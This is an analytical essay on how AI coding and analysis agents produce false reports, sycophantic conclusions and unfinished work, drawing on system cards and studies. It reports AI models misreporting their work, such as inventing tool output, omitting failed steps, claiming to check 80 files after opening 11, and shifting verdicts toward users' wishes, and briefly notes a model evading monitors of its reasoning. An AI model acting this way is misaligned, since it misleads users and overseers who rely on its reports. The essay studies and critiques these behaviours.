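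*Avslöjandet* (Colliander, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of related behaviour in its own models in September 2026, all from training or testing in the previous six months. The cases included models that made up figures and hid mistakes. According to *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI does not believe that the industry has solved such problems well enough to keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer.

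None of this proves that outcome scoring causes most false reports. Published articles usually describe analyses that worked, so a model trained only to continue text might also falsely write that a result "held after adjustment". A better test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, have the grader compare the report with the trace for only one copy, and count the false reports from each.

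### Developers' own figures

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. The 2026 cards report large improvements in some kinds of honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes a test of how honestly models summarise their coding work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), 4.6% of the new model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

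Anthropic ran an earlier test that is closer to the problem of broken tools, asking models to do things that required a tool they did not have, such as a database. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The older models often wrote an imaginary command followed by an imaginary result, as if a program had run. Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, usually explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. When the request referred to a missing attachment, it avoided inventing the contents in 93.8% of cases.

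The newest card, however, reports a worse result on one measure. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such an omission can harm the reader of a data analysis as much as an invented result can. For example, a report can leave out that the adjusted regression failed, and give only the unadjusted drop of 3 points, without containing a false sentence.

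Companies choose these tests and run them on their own products, so figures from different companies are not comparable. A low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Claude Sonnet 5 made up results in 3 of the 100 research runs, but it falsely claimed success in 34.0% of its replies to Zhu and colleagues' requests. The evidence supports a decline in crude inventions, such as imaginary tool output, but is much weaker for a decline in exaggeration and omission.

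### Whether "lying" is the right word

Philosophers traditionally define lying as saying something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. An accountant who misreads a table and reports the wrong total has made a mistake, but if she reads it correctly and reports a different total to please an investor, she has lied. Showing that an agent lied requires evidence, beyond the false sentence in its report, that it had something like a belief about the truth and something like an aim to mislead.

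The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that "bullshit" is a better word. Heiss, in *AI, LLMs, BS, and vibe coding*, a guide for students of data visualisation, quotes their definition: "speech or text produced without concern for its truth". The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter ignores it. On this view, a language model produces convincing text, and its truth makes no difference to the process.

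This describes the "platform crisis" well. It is less convincing for agents that admitted failure in 78.1% of runs after the operating system refused access, since what they wrote clearly depended on whether they had the data. An admission may simply be the most plausible text after an error message, but if a model's plausible text follows the evidence in most cases of one kind, calling the model indifferent to truth doesn't help a user predict its errors. The claim about design has also become harder to defend, because training on checkable outcomes aims at correct answers as well as convincing ones.

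In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison defends the word "lie" on practical grounds. He agrees with critics that models have no intentions and that treating them as people is a mistake. But he thinks new users urgently need to know that ChatGPT's answers can be false, and that "ChatGPT will lie to you" conveys this better than a discussion of terminology. "Hallucinate" and "confabulate" also come from descriptions of human minds, so replacing "lie" with either word would still describe models in human terms.

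The word "lying" is a persuasive warning to new users, but it has two disadvantages for someone checking an analysis. It covers every false statement, including a revenue total that an agent calculated correctly from half a table, and finding that error requires checking the data rather than the agent's honesty. It also suggests a motive, so a reviewer may look only at results that someone would have had a reason to fake, although an agent can also invent unremarkable figures that benefit nobody.

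The term "false report" avoids both problems, but it leaves out part of what "lying" means. In another of Wu's incidents, a weekly review job could not reach its language model, and an ordinary script pasted leftover headings into the review and recorded that a model had written it. The record was false, and the system's own logs could have exposed it, but few people would say the script lied. We would need evidence about what happened inside an agent to call its false report a lie in the traditional sense.

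### Evidence that a model registered the truth

The trace shows what information the model had. If it contains the error message from the adjusted regression, the model had been shown that the regression failed. It might still have given the message little weight, particularly if hundreds of lines of output came between the message and the report. The evidence is stronger if the model restated the truth in its own words, as the agent with the broken neural network did, or as a model on bluffbench did when its private notes described the plot correctly before its answer reversed the description. In these cases, the model had produced a correct statement at one point, but that statement may not have influenced the later one, because nothing forces a model to make two parts of a long text consistent.

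An admission in a model's written reasoning is evidence that the model registered the problem, but reviewers shouldn't treat the absence of one as evidence that it did not, because the written reasoning may leave out things that affect the answer. According to thezvi, OpenAI also found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Researchers can also question the model separately. A test called MASK examines whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or developer pushes it to. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (soundtech2, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was honest in 92% of cases by this measure, although soundtech2 could not independently verify Anthropic's results. A reviewer could apply the same approach to the hospital analysis by giving a fresh copy of the model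 the trace and asking whether the adjusted regression finished. If the copy reliably answers no, the original model could probably have recognised the failure, though this doesn't show that it did so while writing the report.

More direct evidence would have to come from the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. If a probe indicates that the regression failed while the model is writing that the finding held after adjustment, then information about the failure was present inside the model. But the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies failures, such as the words of an error message, and a model can contain information that does not affect what it writes. To rule this out, researchers would have to alter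 the relevant numbers and see whether the report changes.

Even that experiment would mainly test what the model believes. Testing whether it aims to mislead would need a different comparison, for example between runs in which the agent is told that the user will read the trace and runs in which it is told that nobody will. If false reports were much more common when the agent was told nobody would read the trace, and the model's internal states showed the truth equally clearly in both cases, the word "lying" would be much easier to defend.

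## Sycophancy: conclusions that follow the user's wishes

A sycophantic report can be harder to catch than a false one. A reviewer can find a false report by checking it against the agent's own trace, which it contradicts. In a sycophantic report, every number may match the output, while the conclusion is simply the one the user hoped for.

In the hospital example, the board's hope of extending the programme can affect the agent's choice of specification, such as whether it adjusts for severity of illness. It can affect the estimate if the agent runs both versions and reports the unadjusted drop of 3 points instead of the adjusted 2.1. Or it can affect only the verdict, the sentence that answers the manager's question, if the agent reports the adjusted drop of 2.1 points but still writes that the programme worked.

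A change at one of these points doesn't imply a change at the others. Two specifications can give nearly the same estimate, and the same estimate can lead to a cautious verdict or a bold one. A reviewer who compares only the estimates from two runs will miss a change in the verdict.

Researchers also use the word "sycophancy" for behaviour that has little to do with data. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that the term has covered agreeing with a user's false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) separates factual from tonal sycophancy in statistical analysis. The distinction is useful because an agent that compliments the manager's question and then gives a sound answer has not harmed the analysis.

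### Fourteen models and a hospital merger

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) built a dataset with a known answer to test whether a user's wishes would lead models to a different one. The data are simulated monthly prices from six departments in 50 hospitals over five years, and 18 of the hospitals merge partway through. The mergers eventually raise prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and have no effect in the other three departments. The simple average across all six is therefore about 4.17%.

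Comparing prices before and after the merger would give the wrong answer, because the simulation also includes inflation, seasonal patterns and random shocks. Difference-in-differences is suitable because it compares the price change at the merged hospitals with the change at the others. If prices rose by 7% at the merged hospitals and by 5% at the rest, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points. The increases build up over as much as two years, so a competent analysis that averages over the whole period after the merger gives only about 2%. An analyst who models the delay can get closer to 4.17%. The agent therefore has to make analytical choices, as it would with real data.

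Allen and Peterson gave 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI the same file with one of three requests. In the neutral version, the user wanted to "determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". In the other two, the user wanted to "show that" hospitals raise prices, or to show that they do not. Ten models answered each request 30 times, and the four Gemini models answered each 15 times because they cost much more to run. This produced 1,080 responses. They repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160. GPT-5.2 extracted the estimates and methods from each response without being shown which model or request had produced it. A research assistant independently coded 46 responses and almost always agreed with it.

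To measure how far a model gave in to the request to show no increase, they used a ratio they call compliance:

compliance = (neutral estimate − pressured estimate) / neutral estimate.

Both estimates are averages over a model's runs. If a model estimates an increase of 4% after the neutral request and 1% under pressure, its compliance is (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. Compliance is 0 if pressure doesn't change the estimate and 1 if it reduces it to zero. The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero. Allen and Peterson calculated the ratio for each department and averaged the six results.

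Asking Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 to show no increase strongly reduced their estimates. Asking for an increase tended to inflate estimates. The pattern was similar in the retail version, so it did not depend on what the models had learned about hospitals.

The published averages don't show how much of the shift came from changes in the models' methods and how much from changes in how they described their results. Allen and Peterson recorded a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model's regression returned 1.8% after both requests, but under pressure the model called this "no effect", the study would record a fall from 1.8% to 0, although only the verdict had changed. The researchers also report that the requests sometimes altered the models' methods, so some of the specifications probably changed too.

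### Whether more accurate models give in more easily

Allen and Peterson also claim that accuracy and stability trade off. In their results, the models that came closest to the truth after the neutral request were often those whose answers changed most under pressure, and newer models tended to be both more accurate and more compliant. They suggest that a more capable model can find a wider range of defensible ways to analyse the data and infers more from the wording of a request. They also consider that a more capable model might be better at identifying a user's wish as irrelevant, but they think their data favour the trade-off.

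The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that some models gave in. The comparison has only 14 data points, and the paper's main text reports no correlation or significance test for it. A correlation across 14 independent points would have to exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, but these points are not independent, because models from the same company share data and training methods.

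The ratio also behaves badly when the neutral estimate is close to zero, as these invented examples show:

| Neutral estimate | Estimate under pressure to show no increase | Change in points | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | −6 | 0.75 |
| 0.2% | −0.2% | −0.4 | 2 |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | +0.6 | −3 |
| −0.2% | 0% | +0.2 | 1 |

The trivial change in the second row counts for more than twice as much as the large shift in the first. In the last row, the estimate went up, but the formula scores it as full compliance. Three of the six departments had a true effect of zero, so an accurate model's estimates for them should be close to zero. The ratio is therefore least reliable for the most accurate models, which are the ones the claim is about. The averages in the paper's plot stay between roughly −1 and 0.2, so no single ratio seems to have dominated them, but smaller distortions could still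 affect the ranking. Measuring the change in percentage points would avoid the problem.

The accuracy score, which is based on the typical size of a model's error in each department, also has a weakness. A program that always answered "no effect" would be wrong by 8, 10 and 7 points in three departments and exactly right in the others, for an average error of about 4.2 points. This is roughly the error of the best models in the plot. The program would also be perfectly stable, so it would score very well on both measures.

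The drop in the four leading models' estimates does not depend on either score, so it is the more solid finding. Those models are from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

Another objection is that "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices" asks for advocacy. A user preparing one side of a legal case might say this, and a model that argued that side would be doing what the user asked. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present the findings charitably, add caveats or suggest other analyses without changing its conclusions. This is a good answer as far as the estimate itself goes, since a lawyer also needs to know what the data show before arguing from them. But the request both reveals a preference and changes the task, so the experiment cannot show how a model would respond to a user who reveals a preference and then asks for a neutral analysis.

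### Requests that sound like good practice

The Stanford technical report *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested how two agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, responded to four kinds of pressure from the user. Across 640 runs, the agents analyzed data from four published studies that had found no significant effect.

Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. Their estimates were generally stable under ordinary requests, but changed when the user asked for a search through different specifications and described it as a legitimate way to explore the data. The agents seem to have reacted more to how the user described the search than to how it would affect the result.

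Training agents to refuse such searches altogether would be wrong, because running many specifications is good practice if the report gives all the results. Suppose ten defensible analyses of the hospital file estimate that the programme cut readmissions by between 0.9 and 3.4 points. Reporting that range is more informative than reporting any single estimate. Reporting only the 3.4-point drop is p-hacking, which human analysts also often do while believing that their choices are reasonable.

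A published null result does not prove there is no effect, so an estimate that moves away from it is not necessarily less accurate. But the data were the same whatever the user asked for, and a reader who sees only the final estimate would not know the request had influenced it.

### The same estimates with the opposite verdict

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined specifications, estimates and verdicts separately, using the data and question from Breznau and colleagues' many-analysts study of immigration and public support for social policies. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each carried out the project from plan to written conclusion 20 times for each of three requests.

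The first request was neutral, and most of the resulting estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs, and Codex in 3.

The second request described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. Allen and Peterson's experiment lacked a condition that expresses a preference without asking for a particular result. This request comes close, although it assigns the belief to the agent and not to the user. It had almost no effect on the estimates. The average for both agents moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. The number of supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

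The specifications did look different. Claude Code tended to include more countries, and Codex more often controlled for fixed differences between countries and between years. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the belief reorganised the agents' methods. However, no change in an individual choice was statistically detectable, and comparing nearly 200 choices across 20 runs will produce some large differences by chance.

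The third request told the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The middle column of this table gives the share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts:

| Agent and request | Estimates significantly in favour | Runs with a supportive verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
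| Claude Code, told to select supportive results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select supportive results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its conclusion almost always became the one that the request favoured. A reviewer who looked only at the tables of estimates would have thought that the instruction had almost no effect.

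Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. In 11 of the 20 neutral runs, Claude Code specified in its plan what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Under the third request, only 8 plans included such a rule, and the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from 10 to 2.

This explanation seems incomplete, given their own counts. Of the 20 runs under the third request, 18 reached a supportive verdict and only 12 had no rule. At least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must therefore have reached a supportive verdict, compared with none of the 11 in the neutral condition. Having a rule in the plan evidently did not stop the request from influencing the verdict, perhaps because the agent rarely referred to the rule when writing the conclusion.

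In some runs the agent chose a convenient standard of evidence. In one, it concluded that the hypothesis was supported because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. That agreement would be strong evidence if the estimates were independent, but they come from overlapping sets of countries and respondents, so a single chance pattern can push most of them the same way. In another run, the agent accepted a p-value of 0.10.

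The stable estimates also don't rule out p-hacking, because the percentages in the table cover every estimate in a run, not just the ones the conclusion emphasised. An average neutral run of Claude Code produced 53 estimates, of which about ten were significantly negative. An agent could therefore support the hypothesis by selecting from results it already had. To tell whether agents selected different results or only worded their conclusions differently, the researchers would need to compare the estimates that each conclusion relied on.

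Codex's verdicts barely changed, although in more of its plans it counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures of immigration had a significant negative effect. If there is no effect and the two tests are independent, this rule raises the chance of falsely finding a significant negative effect from 2.5% to about 4.9% (1 − 0.975²). Because the two agents differed, the result for Claude Code may not apply to other models. Both agents also analysed only one question.

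Such instructions may sway humans too, but none of Breznau's teams received one. The teams' conclusions also did not follow closely from their estimates, since the share of supportive tests explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

### When the user already has the answer

Someone who asks an agent to reproduce a published study usually hopes the numbers will match. A principal investigator might say "make sure our reproduction aligns with the published findings" and mean it as ordinary quality control. But if the code gives an effect of 0.12 and the paper reports 0.18, an agent could take that request as a reason to change the control variables until it gets 0.18.

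*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of pressure with the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) each attempted 221 tasks, such as recomputing a coefficient, three times in each condition. In 10 tasks, essential data or code was missing, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced from the files. In the last condition, the agents received the paper and were told to try other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones.

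| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, the paper and the instruction to match it | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Overall, the instruction seems to have helped Codex and made no real difference to Claude Code. Codex failed to produce an answer in 17.8% of tasks when it had only the data and code, but in only 0.5% with the instruction. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that having a target made Codex persist when the code failed to run.

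However, the answer the user wanted in these tasks was also the correct one, and it was in the paper. An agent could have scored just as well by copying it as by computing it, so the higher accuracy may partly reflect copying. The impossible tasks are more informative because the answer the user wanted differs from the correct one. In those tasks, the agents sometimes presented numbers from the paper as results they had reproduced, which was false as well as sycophantic.

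The instruction caused only some of these errors. The paper's discussion compares Claude Code's 70.0% under the instruction with the 100% it scored without access to the paper, but compares Codex's 60.0% with the 90.0% it scored with access. If both agents are compared with how they scored when they had the paper but no instruction, the instruction lowered Codex's accuracy by 30 points and raised Claude Code's by about 7. Each percentage for the impossible tasks is based on 30 answers, so Claude Code's gain is two answers. Its accuracy had already fallen from 100% to about 63% when it could see the published numbers but had not been asked to match them. This looks more like the reversed horsepower column, where an expected answer replaced the evidence, than a response to pressure.

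### Why training on human ratings can reward agreement

Raters like agreeable answers as well as correct ones, so training a language model on their ratings can reward agreement. A second program learns from the ratings to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and developers adjust the model so that its answers score higher with this program. Checking whether a conclusion follows from a regression takes time and expertise, so a rater may prefer a welcome conclusion without noticing that the data don't support it.

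Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that raters choose the report with the welcome conclusion over the more cautious one 55% of the time. In the standard method, the difference between the two learned scores is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty, then in the idealised case training multiplies the odds of the welcome conclusion by

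e^(0.20 / β).

With β = 0.1, this is e², or about 7.4. A model that wrote the welcome conclusion in 20% of its reports before training (odds of 1 to 4) would now write it in about 65%. With β = 0.05, the share would be about 93%. These numbers are illustrative, and real training mixes many kinds of ratings, but a model could become strongly sycophantic in this way even if no rater wanted it to misrepresent data.

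There is some evidence of sycophancy outside data analysis. Allen and Peterson cite Perez and colleagues (2023), who found that models trained on ratings agreed with users' political views and factual misconceptions more often than accuracy would justify. They also cite Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in models from several developers and attributed it to ratings that favour pleasing answers and to training text in which people tend to agree with one another.

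Training on ratings is a plausible but untested explanation for sycophancy in data analysis. Asher and colleagues, Allen and Peterson, and both of Alizadeh's teams tested finished products, so none could isolate the effect of the ratings. Another possible explanation is that the models were following instructions, especially for Claude Code's 18 supportive verdicts, because the user had explicitly asked for results that fit the hypothesis. Developers train models to follow instructions partly with ratings, so the two explanations overlap. Codex's verdicts changed only slightly after the same request, which suggests that training on ratings does not inevitably produce strong compliance.

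If ratings cause sycophancy, developers could also use them to reduce it. Developers could have statisticians check the reports before rating them, or reward a model for giving the same estimate whatever result the user hopes for. Allen and Peterson see this as an advantage of models over human analysts, whose biases nobody designed, but they leave open whether models can become more stable without losing accuracy.

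### When an agent should follow the user

Much of what a user wants should influence an analysis. The hospital manager can decide which question to ask, which patients to include and how long the report should be. She may also know things that are not in the file. If she says that planned returns for chemotherapy should not count as readmissions, because they are not a sign that anything went wrong, the agent should exclude them even if this makes the programme look better. Her reason is about what the hospital is trying to measure, and it would be equally valid if the exclusion made the programme look worse.

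An agent should also reconsider when a user disputes a result and gives evidence. If the manager says that one ward closed for renovation in March, the agent should check whether the closure explains that ward's low readmissions. If she says only that the result is disappointing, the agent has no new reason to change the specification, and rerunning the analysis to look for a better number would be the start of p-hacking.

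A user can legitimately ask for an argument as well. The manager may need a memo arguing for extending the programme, and the agent can help her write one without changing the evidence. The memo could state that the best estimate is a drop of 2.1 points, that the data are consistent with a drop of as much as 6, and that another year of the programme would provide the data to settle the matter. It would also have to state that the data are consistent with no benefit, because board members who read only the memo would otherwise take a request for more time as proof that the programme works.

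## Laziness: doing less than was asked

An analysis can be accurate and honest and still leave out most of the data. If an agent analyses three of the hospital's eight wards correctly and then stops, the manager learns nothing about the other five. An agent that runs out of turns or can't open the remaining files has also done less than she asked, but that is not laziness, because it could not have continued.

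### Forms of unfinished work

An agent may read the beginning of a file and assume that the rest looks the same. If the hospital file is in date order, the first 20 rows might all contain a severity score even though the hospital stopped recording it in June. An agent that read only those rows would treat the column as complete.

Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe several other forms in *VIDEE*. They ran ten sessions in which Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, analysed 2,000 news articles. In one session, the agent had to count the people and organisations mentioned. It joined the articles into one long text, cut it off after a million characters and counted the names in what remained. The count therefore covered only 500 to 700 of the 2,000 articles. The code ran normally, so this was also a silent error.

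Using part of the data is sometimes fine. A random sample of 600 of these articles would estimate the share that mention a given politician to within about 3.3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. The first 600 articles can give a much worse estimate, because files are often sorted by date or newspaper, so cutting off the end removes whole months or newspapers.

In another session, while waiting for a long job to finish, the agent wrote a demonstration script that processed only 50 articles. It later presented the script's output as the full analysis. Agents can also replace the right method with a quicker one. When asked how the newspapers' priorities differed, the agent counted keywords for topics it had chosen in advance, so it couldn't discover any topic missing from its list. The right method was topic modelling, which derives the topics from the articles themselves.

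These are single sessions with a model from early 2025, and Lee and colleagues were presenting a system that gives people more control over agents. The sessions illustrate what can go wrong but not how often.

An agent might also leave placeholder code, such as a function for the adjusted regression with the comment "add the model here" where the model should be. If the function returns nothing, the code will probably fail later and reveal that the model is missing. But if it returns the unadjusted result, everything runs, and only someone who reads the code can see that the adjustment was never made.

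Agents can also write a report without first reading the material. *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tested ten models in public service scenarios, found that agents given an explicit instruction acted without reading the records, while agents that could decide for themselves read the records but did not act. The study measured reading on only two files, so it is weak evidence about larger jobs.

### Eighty files, eleven opened

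The best-known case is a second-hand account from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reported in the *Fortune* article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026). A user gave Claude Code 80 files and told it to check each one, flag problems and fix what it could. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The article doesn't identify the user or the model version.

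The claim about the other 69 files was a false report. How much harm it did depends on what was in them. Suppose that 5 of the 80 files are faulty and that the agent picks its 11 at random. The first faulty file is among the 69 unopened ones with probability 69/80, the second is then among the remaining 68 with probability 68/79, and so on. The chance that the agent sees none of the five is

(69 × 68 × 67 × 66 × 65) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ≈ 0.47.

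So the agent would find nothing wrong about 47% of the time, and the user would conclude that all 80 files were fine. Its chance of finding all five faulty files is about 1 in 52,000. Even an agent that opens 75 of the 80 files has a 28% chance of missing at least one faulty file.

Agents don't choose files at random, so the real odds could be better or worse. An agent that opens the files with the most suspicious names may find more faults. One that opens files in alphabetical order and stops early will find none if the faulty files are all near the end of the list.

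### Tests with hundreds of files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this behaviour under controlled conditions. They wrote five review tasks, each with 100 to 519 files and one to four planted faults. The tasks included finding the security risks in a billing service and deciding whether 240 mathematical proofs were ready to sign off. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

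The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though a file counted as opened if the model received just one line found only in that file. Claude Fable 5 did best, opening every file in 47 of its 100 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not open every file in any of its 40 runs. When agents left files unopened, most of their reports either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap.

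All eight proprietary models could fit every collection of files in their context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). The billing service's files filled only 3.5% of the smallest window, yet in one run on them, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and missed all four planted faults.

Smyth and colleagues then ran six of the models again with an additional instruction. Half of the runs told the agent to do all the work itself, and the other half told it to hand substantial parts to subagents, which are separate agents that report back to it. The table shows how many of 100 runs opened every file:

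| Model | Main test, no such instruction | Told to work alone | Told to use subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 26 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 72 | 94 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 43 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 39 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 25 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 53 | 76 |

With subagents, every model completed more reviews, and the share of planted faults that appeared in the reports rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Claude Opus 5 used no subagents in the main test, yet telling it to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself" apparently raised its complete reviews from 39 to 72. The runs were from separate experiments, so something else may have differed, but the result suggests that the model could often have read the remaining files.

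Some of the unopened files may not have been failures to follow the request. Most tasks asked for a short brief on the whole collection, and Smyth and colleagues accept that an agent may legitimately search for relevant passages instead of reading everything. Simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so they made the collections large and scattered the evidence. The 67.9% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary jobs.

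Still, reviews that left files unopened missed 57.5% of the planted faults, compared with 32.4% for reviews that opened every file. Some of this gap may exist because the tasks differed in difficulty as well as in length. Agents reported a fault 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

Even among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, some runs restated the wrong step in its correct form and approved the proof. Similarly, other models given the reversed horsepower data described the usual trend instead of the one in the data.

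### Long lists and long answers

An agent can answer every item on a long list and still do the work worse than on a short one. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and models at screening 1,131 records for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. Each record had a title and usually an abstract. The screeners had to keep any study that might be eligible, so that someone could read it in full.

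One researcher kept 82.9% of the studies that turned out to be eligible, and a team of four assistants kept 82.3%. GPT-5.4 kept 82.6% when it received the records in files of about 100, but 66.8% when it received them all at once. Gemini 3 kept 77.2% and 66.1%, respectively. The researchers found no obvious gaps in the final data, so counting the rows would not have revealed the problem.

This might not be laziness. GPT-5.4 was stricter when it received all the records at once, keeping 34.6% of them compared with about 44% in its first run with smaller files. Smaller portions were also not always better, since it kept 79.7% of the eligible studies when it worked through the records in groups of ten.

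The comparison also favours the smaller files, because the researchers checked eligibility only for studies that had passed at least one of four screenings. The four included one run of each model with smaller files but no run with everything at once, so an eligible study kept only by an all-at-once run would not have counted. This probably explains only part of the gap, because a second GPT-5.4 run with smaller files was also not among the four but still kept 82.9%. However, that second run tended to keep the same studies as the first, which helped its score.

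Older models also wrote less than users requested. In a small test in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for 1,000 and gave five items when asked for eight. It was capable of the full length, because it wrote 988 words when the 1,000-word request also told it to be as thorough as possible. Ma and Liu also raised the randomness of the output, which may have contributed. *LIFEBench* (2025) describes models that refused requests for very long texts or supplied only an outline or summary, though users can at least see these shortfalls.

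An agent that rarely skips any one part of a task can still leave a task with many parts incomplete, just as a low error rate per cell means that most large spreadsheets contain an error. An agent that completes each part with 95% probability, independently of the others, completes all eight wards 66% of the time and all 80 files less than 2% of the time. Ma and Liu cite Harada and colleagues (2024), who found that a model's chance of following every instruction in a request fell roughly in this way as the number of instructions grew.

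*FilingLoop* (2026) shows that agents can finish a task without meeting all of its requirements. Its agents had to review and revise companies' public disclosures. Both versions of the system it introduces finished 379 of 380 tasks, but one failed at least one requirement in 364 of these, and the other in 360. These counts don't separate requirements the agents ignored from ones they attempted and got wrong.

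There is less evidence of this kind about statistical work. In the reproduction of 48 social science papers, GPT-5.4 did not produce every coefficient, but some of the missing ones were impossible to compute from the files. The evidence that models write placeholder code, or that agents stop partway through a series of regressions, is mostly individual cases and complaints.

### Complaints in 2023 and 2026

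Nolan reports that users have complained sporadically since 2023 that ChatGPT was getting lazy. Such complaints can't prove that a model has changed, because people are more likely to notice a fault after others have mentioned it.

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, criticised Claude Code on the basis of more than 6,800 coding sessions, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. The programmer benvanik (2026) posted an analysis with matching figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from benvanik's logs. It covers 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April.

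In the first two weeks, the agent read 6.6 files per edit. Between 8 and 23 March, it read 2.0 files per edit. The share of its edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A script blocked the agent from stopping when it used phrases such as "good stopping point". This happened 173 times after 8 March and never before.

The count of 173 is weaker evidence than it looks. The user wrote the script in response to the problem, so the count may have been zero earlier only because the script did not exist yet. The largest category, with 73 cases, is phrases such as "existing issue", which can be true. Only 18 cases are listed as premature stopping, and another 40 as asking whether to continue.

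Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product, all of which the company had reversed or fixed by 20 April:

| Change | In effect | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
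| An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more | 16 to 20 April | Scores on one test fell by 3% |

These dates only partly match the logs. The instruction to be brief came two weeks after the logs end, and the bug overlaps only with their last week. The lower reasoning setting was in effect for most of March, but the number of files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the last week of January to 2.8 in the week of 16 February.

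Something else must therefore have contributed to the fall. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so the early sessions may have used a different model. The user may also have moved to coding tasks that need less reading. The logs come from one person's projects, and Anthropic has an interest in blaming faults it has already fixed, so neither account is enough to establish why the agent read less.

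### What could cause it

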